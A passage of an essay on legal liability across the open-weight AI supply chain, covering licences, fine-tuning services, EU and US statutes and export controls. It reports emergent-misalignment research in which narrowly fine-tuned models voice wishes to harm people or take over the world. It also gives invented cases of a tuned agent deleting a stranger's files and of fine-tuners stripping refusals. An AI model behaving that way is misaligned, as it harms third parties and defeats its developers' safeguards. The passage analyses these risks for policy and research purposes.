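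The same ban may stop useful research. Someone who removes Ergo's refusals in order to measure how much the model could help an attacker appears to break the licence, even though a careful developer would want to know the answer. Partly for this reason, Henderson and Lemley think courts have good grounds not to enforce many of these terms. They accept that developers would then have fewer tools against misuse, but they would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid than leave that decision to "private fiat".

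### What happens to licences in later versions

Restrictions meant to bind later users depend on everyone in the chain passing them on. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 models and datasets that prominent organisations had labelled with simple open-source licences on Hugging Face. Only seven, or 1.5%, included both the licence text and a copyright notice. None of the 116 from Google or the 133 from Meta did. The missing files probably did no harm, since these licences allow almost everything. But if large companies often leave out a page of standard text, it is unlikely that every hobbyist will copy a long list of restrictions.

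Laufer and colleagues found 162 types of licence among about two million models on Hugging Face. When a derivative model's licence differed from its parent's, it tended to restrict commercial use less. Some people took a model licensed only for non-commercial use and released their own version under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

Changing a model's licence label doesn't necessarily free the next user from the original restrictions. If the original developer holds copyright in the weights, whoever changed the label can't grant permissions they never had, and the next user may infringe without knowing it. If the developer has only a contract, the next user never agreed to it and may be free to ignore the ban. Jewitt and colleagues found relabelling in about a third of cases where an application used a model. This relabelling therefore matters most if weights aren't protected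 by copyright.

Better software could catch many of these mistakes. Jewitt and colleagues built a program that encodes almost 200 licence clauses and could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts they found in applications. This would help businesses that want to comply, but it wouldn't show whether anyone was obeying a ban on fraud, because the program compares licence texts and can't observe how people use a model.

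### What a ban does for the releaser's duty

Suppose the company in the invented case publishes its weights under a licence that forbids fraud and requires users to keep agents away from other people's files.

In version A, the ban on fraud does not discharge the company's duty to the victims, because they never agreed to the licence and it can't take away their right to sue. Disclaimers have the same limit. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 rules out liability "in an action of contract, tort or otherwise", but that can bind only the people who accept the licence. The ban takes almost no effort to include, but it is also nearly useless as a precaution, because a person willing to commit a crime is unlikely to be deterred by a licence. Under the Hand formula, the company would therefore rarely be careless for leaving it out, and including it would not excuse the company from taking a precaution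 that works.

The clause about agents is more useful in version B, because the customer is honest and may follow it. Suppose 1,000 businesses use the model as an agent, and each has a 1% chance of an accident that costs a stranger $5,000. The expected loss is

1,000 × 0.01 × $5,000 = $50,000.

If 300 businesses follow the instruction and it prevents all their accidents, a single sentence cuts the expected loss by $15,000, to $35,000. The company should still remove the agent's dangerous tendency if it could do so for $20,000. The clause also protects strangers only if it reaches the customer, and a fine-tuning service may drop it. A clear warning in the model card would do as much good, whether or not weights have copyright. Amazon's statement that it has not tested Ergo for uses that EU law classes as high-risk is similarly helpful, because an employer who wants to screen job applicants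 can see from it which tests are missing.

A ban can also be evidence that the company foresaw the misuse, but it is usually weak evidence. Many licences forbid fraud in much the same words, which shows only that developers know some people will try it. A specific observation is stronger evidence. KIberblick reports that after previewing Large 4, Mistral said it had seen signs that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier. If somebody later used the model for such an attack, Mistral could hardly call it unforeseeable. Developers gain little protection by keeping quiet, because foreseeability in negligence law depends on what a reasonable developer would have anticipated, whether or not this one wrote it down. Moonshot is therefore little protected by having no list of bans in K3's licence.

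A ban on fraud in a model's licence helps the company most if victims accuse it of encouraging fraud. The ban is some evidence that the company didn't want the fraudster's business, though a court would give it little weight if the company also advertised to fraudsters. A sincere ban also lessens moral blame because it shows that the company doesn't share the fraudster's purpose, but it doesn't change how much the model helped.

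Whether the ban is sincere depends partly on what the company does when it learns of a breach. It can't fairly be expected to search every computer for fraudsters, but if someone sends it a link to a version of its model advertised for writing scams, it can report the page to the hosting site in a few minutes. If it ignores such reports, it will struggle to argue that the ban was a serious precaution. A company that runs the model on its own machines can also enforce the clause by closing the fraudster's account.

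## Fine-tuning services: duties of a contributor who keeps control

A fine-tuning service can close a fraudster's account because it trains the model for the customer and often runs it too. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes the usual steps:

1. The customer collects examples, each pairing a request with the answer the model should give. OpenAI requires at least 10 and recommends starting with 50.
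2. The customer uploads the file and chooses a model.
3. OpenAI's machines adjust the model's weights so that it produces answers like those in the file.
4. The customer tests the tuned model on examples kept out of the training, then uses it over the internet.

As Stanford HAI notes, companies with closed models let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. Microsoft likewise lets customers delete a model they have tuned for its hosted service, but not download it. The American company Thinking Machines Lab, however, lets customers of its Tinker service download the tuned weights of certain open models, according to its *Service Terms of Use* (2026).

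A service that hosts the tuned model can read the training examples, test the model and switch it off, so it has less excuse for doing nothing than a publisher of weights. If the service hands over the weights instead, it has to take its precautions beforehand, because afterwards it has no more control than any other publisher.

### How narrow training can damage a model

Customers can make a model less safe without meaning to. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets could weaken a model's safety training (cited in Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, 2025).

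In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The tuned model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to coding, including statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world. The team called this effect emergent misalignment.

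The team compared this model with three others:

- A copy trained on secure code did not become malicious.
- Neither did a copy trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer-security class. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seemed to depend on the assistant harming an unsuspecting user.
- A copy trained to comply with harmful requests complied far more often, but rarely gave malicious answers to ordinary questions.

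The last comparison matters to a service, because a test that only counts refusals could miss emergent misalignment.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that malicious answers made up 20% of responses to eight questions that Betley's team had selected for showing interesting behaviour, and 6% of responses to 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure better indicates how widely the problem had spread.

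In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice by training models on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct answers did not have this effect. Subtle mistakes did slightly more harm than obvious ones, and they are harder to find in a customer's file.

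Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They separated the model's internal activity into features that correspond to recognisable concepts and compared them before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which responds strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, and that training it on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with their other habits.

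*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web text with recurring stories about villains and domination. It would be unreasonable to blame the charity for collecting novels with villains in them, so the precautions have to come later in the chain.

Other teams have found the effect less reliable. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but it appeared both times they ran the training in only two of 12 open-weight models. Each had more than 200 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and describes the cause as unresolved.

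The practical findings are more encouraging. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they began to misbehave. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by the eighth of 40 training steps and still behaved no worse than a copy trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that produced misbehavior, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. Wang and colleagues repaired a misbehaving GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. That may not always work so well, because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that an almost instant repair in its own experiments was largely due to the length of the training answers.

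An honest customer's file would rarely resemble these datasets. In Wang and colleagues' tests, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, or three quarters of the code was insecure. The business letters in version B are therefore more likely to make the model slightly less cautious than to make it malicious. In either case, the service can measure the change without knowing its cause. Findings on damage from tuning have been published for several years, so the service can hardly call such damage unforeseeable.

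### Checking the customer and the data

Before training, a service should find out who the customer is and what the model is for. A business that wants its letters in a consistent tone need only give a verified payment method and a sentence about the purpose, but a customer who wants a model that never refuses should have to explain why. Thinking Machines Lab requires accurate account details and forbids customers from hiding their identity. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could also refuse customers who have previously modified a model in forbidden ways, but this would require a shared register.

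The service should also screen the training examples. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes automatic checks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the software finds too much harmful material, the training job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure.

The fraudster's file in version A could pass, because a polite letter asking a pensioner to confirm bank details contains none of those things. A service that trains models to write letters should therefore also look for signs of fraud. Screening can still miss harmful data, especially when a customer disguises it.

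A fraud screen would also flag many honest customers. Suppose 10 of a service's 10,000 customers are fraudsters, and the screen catches nine of them but also flags 2% of the honest ones, or about 200. Then only

9 ÷ 209 ≈ 4%

of the flagged customers are fraudsters. Rejecting all 209 would be unfair, but a member of staff could read each file and ask the customer about it. At $50 each, the reviews would cost about $10,450. If stopping each fraudster saved victims $20,000, the reviews would prevent losses of $180,000. Under the Hand formula, a service that skipped them would be careless.

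### Testing the tuned model

Clean data does not guarantee a safe model, so the service should test the tuned model too. OpenAI checks each tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and instructions for illicit acts. If too many answers in a category fail, it blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks it if harmful answers are too common. Thinking Machines Lab doesn't promise any such test in its terms, which make the customer responsible for deciding whether the training data are suitable.

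OpenAI's and Microsoft's categories cover a model's responses but not its actions as an agent, so the model in version B could pass every test and still delete the stranger's records. OpenAI sensibly advises customers to run their own tests for their intended use, but a small business may not know how. If the service knows the customer wants an agent, it should at least try the original and tuned models on the same dummy files.

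The test has to be large enough to find uncommon faults. If a model wrongly deletes something in 1% of tasks, the chance that 100 independent test tasks reveal nothing is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

With 300 tasks it falls to about 5%. Because software can run and score these tasks, the larger test need not cost much more.

Testing during training would make early stopping possible. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that, during a run, Tinker can save copies of a model and lets customers send it test prompts. OpenAI saves a copy only after each full pass through the data, but Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned within a single pass. So for GPT-4o they instead made each adjustment to the weights much smaller, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept almost 98% of the task performance.

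### Warnings, records and suspension

A service should tell the customer what it tested and what it left out. "Passed our safety checks" could mislead a customer who is about to give an agent access to a shared database. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the company's own published models, requires businesses to tell their users about known material limitations. But a business can only pass on what it knows, and the stranger in version B is not one of its users. The service has to warn the customer in time to change what the agent can do.

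If the original model turns out to be faulty, the service should also tell the developer and any other customers who tuned the same model. It can do this only if it keeps records of which model it used, the training settings and the test results.

Keeping records can conflict with privacy, since training files may contain legal letters or trade secrets. Microsoft keeps only the final verdict of its safety evaluation, which protects the customer, but an investigator would learn very little about version B from it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the detailed test scores and a hash of the training file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the letters, but if the customer later produced the file, an investigator could confirm that it was the one used in training. A fraudster would delete the file, so the service should keep suspicious files for longer.

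The service also has to act on what it learns. Thinking Machines Lab can suspend a customer immediately if the use could be fraudulent or poses a security risk to a third party. It gives customers 30 days to collect their stored weights after an ordinary termination, but does not promise this to those it terminated for breaking the rules. Its terms give it "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor use. That may mean it owes its customers no duty to monitor, but it can't bind victims. A service that receives a credible report of fraud should look into it within a day or two and suspend the model if the report seems true.

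### Cost, privacy and self-hosted tuning

Safety checks sometimes block innocent work. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a model trained to plan data analyses failed OpenAI's tests, even when the customer repeated the training on a dataset that had passed before. Someone replied that OpenAI had issued an update to fix the problem. A blocked customer should therefore get a reason and a way to appeal. Microsoft waives the charge for a training run if the model fails its safety test.

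Some customers can't send their data to an outside service. Thinking Machines Lab promises not to train its own models on customers' files, but it forbids customers to upload legally protected information, including health and financial data, so a hospital may have to tune an open-weight model on its own machines. Williams and colleagues also warn that a duty to monitor could encourage widespread surveillance, particularly if companies have to keep chat logs for long periods. That objection applies more strongly to reading every conversation than to testing the model once before use.

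Competition may limit what services can demand. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports growing demand for open-weight models that organisations can tune and run on infrastructure they control. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. According to a company email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, and tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft, however, has extended GPT-4o tuning for its existing customers. Businesses that would once have used OpenAI's service, with its 13 safety checks, may now tune a model with no outside checks.

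If strict duties made services slower or dearer, more customers would leave. But this is a weak reason to drop the duties. Suppose 1,000 honest customers tune agents, and each untested agent has a 2% chance of causing an accident, compared with 0.5% for a tested one. Without tests there would be 20 accidents. If testing drove away 50 customers, who then tuned untested models themselves, the expected number would be

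950 × 0.005 + 50 × 0.02 = 5.75.

Even if half the customers left, there would be only about 12 or 13. Testing would do more harm than good only if fine-tuning at home were much riskier than using an untested service.

Fraudsters have more reason to leave than honest customers do, so counting rejections will overstate how much fraud customer checks prevent. The checks still slow fraudsters down, and some fraudsters lack the skill to tune a model on their own.

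### Developer, service or customer?

Williams and colleagues ask who should be responsible when someone modifies another company's model. They consider three policies: regulating the people who make modifications, requiring the original developer to guard against dangerous modifications, and relying on tort law and voluntary guidance.

The original developer usually has the most money, but it can't predict every change others will make to its model. Customers may know little about the model, and there are many of them. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows such changes, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Regulating all of them would be expensive and could drive small firms out of the market. Tort law avoids that burden, but victims would struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model.

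Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance. When governments regulate the original developers, they should also require those developers to consider how others might change their models. People who modify a model should have duties of their own only if the original model is already regulated and they either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or have other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. They would then have to register and show either that the risk had not risen too far or that they had dealt with it.

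This is a sensible way to spare thousands of harmless projects, especially since Williams and colleagues found few verified cases of modifications causing concrete harm. But the second condition could reward services for not testing their models, since a service that never tests will seldom have reason to believe that a model is dangerous. One suggested warning sign is heavy use of computing. EU guidance also uses this measure, with a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. This threshold would miss emergent misalignment, which fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can cause. A service should therefore have to run a basic test before its duties depend on what it knew.

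The proposal also barely covers independent tuning services. A developer that tunes its own closed model can vet customers, monitor modifications and restrict them. Williams and colleagues accept that many such duties would be impractical for a developer that publishes its weights. The service in the invented case can do all three, even though it did not build the model. Regulators could also inspect one service far more easily than its thousands of customers. The service should therefore take on these duties. The developer should remain responsible for faults in the original model, and the customer for describing the intended use honestly and limiting what the agent can reach.

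Contracts currently put much more of the cost on the customer. Thinking Machines Lab requires customers to cover its losses from claims about their data or their tuning. It caps its own liability to customers at $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, with exceptions such as gross negligence and breaking the law. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) protect business customers against some copyright claims, unless the customer lacked the right to use the training files.

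It is fair to make customers pay for problems they caused or hid, such as using stolen files. It is less fair in version B, where an honest business might have to pay for a fault that the service could have found with 300 automatic tests. In version A, the fraudster's promise to cover the service's losses is probably worthless.

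## How statutes and bills divide duties along the chain

Unlike a contract, a statute can impose duties on contributors who never agreed to them. Legislators have so far used this power mainly on the developers of large models. The AI laws of 2025 and 2026 require documents, tests and reports more often than compensation, and they impose hardly any duties on dataset curators and labelers.

### What the EU requires of model developers

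The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models, which can competently do many different tasks, since 2 August 2025. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Offering the model as a free download counts as putting it on the market, so the company in the invented case could be a provider even without an office in Europe.

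Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documentation for regulators, and tell firms that build on its model what the model can and can't do. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the last two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and usage information, and if the licence lets everyone use, change and share the model without monetisation. Kimi K3's licence would probably fail this test, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement.

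In version B, the fine-tuning service needs to know whether the company ever tested its model as an agent with access to files, but the exemption means an open-source developer doesn't have to tell it. The service has the weights and can run the test itself, but reading about it in a document would take less work.

In the Commission's template for the training-data summary, providers list the large public datasets they used and the web domains they used most heavily. The charity's dataset might appear there by name, so a journalist could trace it. The charity has no duties under these rules because a dataset isn't a model. The summary also wouldn't show that anyone had warned the charity about scam scripts.

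The open-source exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the provider can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model whose abilities match those of the most advanced ones. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Protection from theft stops mattering once the provider publishes the weights, but whether it should publish them may depend on its duty to reduce risks.

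Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. The fines don't go to victims, who must rely on the Product Liability Directive or national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that carelessness had caused harm, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gap with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for liability rules. The withdrawal matters most to people like the fraud victims in version A, because the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover lost savings.

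### Suppliers of other parts

The AI Act places lighter duties on most other suppliers. Article 25 covers suppliers of tools, services or components for a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants. They must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to meet its duties. The Act's recitals mention training, retraining and testing models, so the article could cover a fine-tuning service and perhaps a labelling firm. In version B, the Act would require no such agreement, because tidying a customer's files isn't a high-risk use.

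The article exempts anyone who publishes a component under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The recitals only encourage these contributors to write datasheets and model cards. The exemption is reasonable for a volunteer who publishes a small tool, but too lenient for a curator whose dataset goes into hundreds of models, because the curator may be the only one who has heard about a fault.

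### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model could also become a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original model.

Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token, so a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needed about

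6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Now suppose the fine-tuning service trains this model on 100 million tokens, about a quarter of a million business letters. That takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations,

which is 50,000 times below the line. The service would have to train on five trillion tokens to cross it. Even then, it would only have to document its own changes and the data it added.

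The original model is below the threshold for systemic risk. Training the same model on 25 trillion tokens would have used 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have put it over the threshold, and the company would have lost its open-source exemption.

The Commission's draft of April 2025 set a stricter test, a fixed limit of 3 × 10²¹ operations for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The service would have reached that limit with about seven billion tokens, 1/700 of the number needed under the final rule. Few tuning services would have reached even the lower limit, so the change mostly reassured businesses that were unlikely to become providers anyway. The guidelines don't bind courts, and the Court of Justice could still read the Act differently.

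### Does computing power track danger?

Legislators like thresholds based on training compute because a developer can calculate the figure before training begins and others can check it against the hardware. Among general-purpose models of the same period, those trained with more compute are usually more capable. A high threshold also spares thousands of small projects from paperwork.

But even for original models, training compute is only loosely related to how much harm a model could do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) raises the problem that smaller models can acquire worrying abilities through more efficient training. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2027, well below the EU's threshold, and could do just as much harm.

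Specialised models are harder to cover with a compute threshold. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, which by the formula above took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Its makers left human viruses out of the training data because they considered the danger real, but a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would not have covered the model. The deepfake models that people tune in 15 minutes on a home computer use far less compute.

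The link between compute and danger is weakest for modifications. Training on a few thousand examples can remove a model's refusals or cause emergent misalignment, while continued training on trillions of ordinary web pages may change its behaviour much less. Basing the limit on the original model's compute makes this worse, because it lets someone modify a larger model more before becoming a provider, when the limit should be lower for larger models if they are more dangerous.

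Computing power is a fair way to decide which original models regulators should inspect first. For a modified model, it would be better to run the same tests before and after the change. The AI Act's definition of a provider allows this, since the one-third rule appears only in the guidelines.

### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

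The derivatives included copies that other people had fine-tuned. A fine-tuner took over the developer's duties only after using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer still had to consider what others might do to its model and be able to shut down the copies it controlled.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the bill would stifle open-source development by holding original developers responsible for other people's misuse. Supporters could reply that it required only reasonable care, so a developer wouldn't be liable for a modification nobody could have anticipated. This reply works for unusual modifications but is weaker for the most common one, removing a model's refusals, which every developer can foresee. If a model without its refusals would give real help with a biological weapon, the developer's only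 adequate precautions might be to withhold the weights or remove the dangerous knowledge before release. That is a heavy burden, but it would fall only on the developer of a model with that ability.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. The objection is sound, but it is a reason to add a test of models' abilities rather than to have no rule. According to the Carnegie Endowment, state legislators responded to the controversy by shifting their focus from liability to transparency.

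### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

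California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties.

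New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. The bill its legislature had passed would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought the law "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York still has a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents, at 72 hours.

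SB 53 doesn't exempt open-source models, and letting others modify or copy a model counts as deploying it. But a fine-tuning service becomes a frontier developer only if it uses enough computing itself, so tuning somebody else's large model on a few thousand letters wouldn't make it one. Training the invented company's 70-billion-parameter model took about one-sixteenth of the computing needed to reach the threshold, so nobody in the invented case would owe anything under SB 53.

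The harm must also be very large, with a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". This wording avoids the marginal-risk test's problem of a rising baseline, because a developer can cite a textbook as the existing source but not a rival's chatbot.

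SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their precautions and keep to them, and a developer with a weak framework may comply more easily than one with an ambitious framework. Brookings therefore overstates the law's effect when it argues that the catastrophic-risk standard turns an abstract debate into a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. Victims can't sue under SB 53, since only the state's attorney general can enforce its penalties. But a published framework may help a victim bring an ordinary negligence claim, because it records which dangers the developer foresaw and which tests it considered reasonable.

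The penalties are small for companies of this size. IAPP says the three states cap liability at between $1 million and $3 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum would be at least 3%. A federal draft of June 2026 would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so ignoring one duty for a month could have cost $30 million.

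An older California law, AB 2013, covers more of the chain. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level description of their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted works. The law applies regardless of how much computing power was used in training, and it covers anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, for instance by fine-tuning it. A service that tunes a chatbot for a public website might have to describe the data, though one that tunes a model for a customer's internal files probably wouldn't.

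### Lighter duties for open-source contributors

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, created a category between complete exemption and a manufacturer's full duties, called the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation other than the manufacturer that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A typical example is a foundation that looks after a widely used web server.

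A steward must write down and follow a security policy, including how it handles reports of flaws. It must cooperate with regulators and report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as far as it takes part in developing the software. The reporting duty began in September 2026, and the others follow in December 2027. Regulators can't fine a steward for breaking these rules, and individual volunteers who contribute code have no duties under them.

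The Act doesn't cover datasets, but the category would suit the charity. A similar law could require it to publish an address for reports, investigate them promptly and warn the users it knows about. These duties would have applied to the ignored email about scam scripts and to the report that one of LAION's engineers took seven months to answer. They cost little and don't require the charity to predict what anyone will do with its data.

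The ban on fines is more doubtful. It reassures organisations that depend on donations, but it also means that a steward who refuses to cooperate faces little penalty. A better rule might forbid fines for honest mistakes but allow a modest fine for ignoring a regulator's written order. The lighter duties also should not apply to a company that releases weights to win customers for its paid services, since it can afford to meet a manufacturer's duties.

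California faced a similar problem with its Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025. From 2027, the law requires companies that provide operating systems to ask for a user's age during device setup and pass an age bracket to apps. Volunteers who publish a free operating system may have no user accounts, and anyone can delete the age question from their code. In 2026, legislators considered an amendment for open-source software.

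Relief for the volunteers makes sense because a company that sells laptops with the free system can add the question itself, so the child is no less protected. The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards that somebody downstream can easily add, such as age checks or request filters. It doesn't apply to dangerous knowledge inside the weights, because a filter on one business's copy doesn't protect anyone from the other copies.

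### The federal bills

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier models, but it had three serious proposals by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous one |
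| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. That is a change for FRONTIER, whose original sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The original version also varied its duties by developer size.

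Senate leaders were working on another plan in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a release, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The plan would override state AI laws. If the final text also displaced state negligence law, a stranger could lose an existing claim, and only the government could enforce the duty that replaced it.

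A power to block releases matters more for open weights than for closed models. If regulators approve a closed model and later discover a danger, they can order the company to switch it off. Approval of open weights is practically final, so regulators have reason to ask for stronger evidence and take longer. Hashim and colleagues criticise SAFE because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but a halting order couldn't recall open weights published during those 18 months.

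SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits version B unusually closely, since the agent there deletes a stranger's records without being asked. If the final wording makes liability strict, the stranger might no longer have to prove that anybody was careless. SAFE would do less for the victims in version A, because the fraudster intended the harm and the model only wrote the letters. It is less clear how the wording would apply to a case between the two, such as one where a criminal tells an agent to steal money from a bank and it also attacks a hospital, which neither the developer nor the criminal intended.

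Trahan has separately proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next Congress.

### Who answers for a fine-tuned copy

For an open-weight developer, the most important detail of SAFE's liability rule is whether "their models" includes copies that other people have fine-tuned. If it does, a developer could be liable for behaviour that someone else added, and no developer could test every fine-tuned version of a popular model.

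A statute could make the original developer liable for dangerous tendencies its model already had, and the modifier liable for those it added or made worse. Without such a rule, a developer might escape liability for its own mistakes whenever someone makes a trivial change. Suppose a company's model deletes files without permission in 3% of test tasks, and still does so in 3% after a fine-tuning service trains it on business letters. The tuning didn't cause the danger, so the company should remain liable. If the rate instead rises from 0.1% to 3%, nearly all the danger came from the tuning, and the service would be liable for the increase.

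This division is harder to apply to safeguards. If a tuner removes a model's refusals, the original model already had the dangerous ability but wouldn't have used it. The developer should be responsible for the resulting harm only if it could have foreseen the removal and had a reasonable alternative, such as filtering the training data.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, goes further in a model bill for state legislatures. A developer that releases weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any derivative. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect. All the frontier developers in the chain would be "jointly and severally liable", so a victim could collect the full amount from any of them.

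Suppose a catastrophe costs $1 billion, and a court attributes 20% of it to the developer that published the weights and 80% to another frontier developer that tuned them. If the second can pay only $100 million, the first owes the remaining $900 million. This protects victims if a developer goes bankrupt, and it gives the first developer a strong reason to consider who might use its work. It also makes the first developer cover the liabilities of others whom it can't choose, inspect or charge. An insurer would struggle to price that risk, although the five-year limit helps.

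Strict liability is easier to defend for a catastrophe than for ordinary accidents, because nobody may be able to prevent the catastrophe once the weights are published. But the word "foreseeable" would protect developers less than it seems to, since almost any developer can foresee that somebody will remove a model's safeguards. So the bill would discourage publishing a dangerous model even when its benefits clearly outweighed the risk. A fairer version would let the developer reduce its liability by showing that it had tested a deliberately corrupted copy, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss, and that independent evaluators had accepted the results.

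In a second model bill, on product liability, the Future of Life Institute observes that frontier developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to downstream businesses. The same concern applies to fine-tuning contracts that make customers cover the service's losses. A statute could let courts enforce such contracts between large companies, which can bargain, but not against a small customer who had no way to find the fault.

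### Export controls

Governments can also try to keep model weights out of particular countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the weights were published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

The export rule exempted published weights, even though they were the easiest for a rival to get. An export licence controls who receives something, so it doesn't suit weights that a developer releases to everyone. To keep an open model out of one country, the government would have to stop the developer from publishing it anywhere, including to American hospitals and universities. Export controls work better on advanced chips, which nobody can download. Chip controls affect who can train or run the largest models but do little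 about small ones that have already spread.

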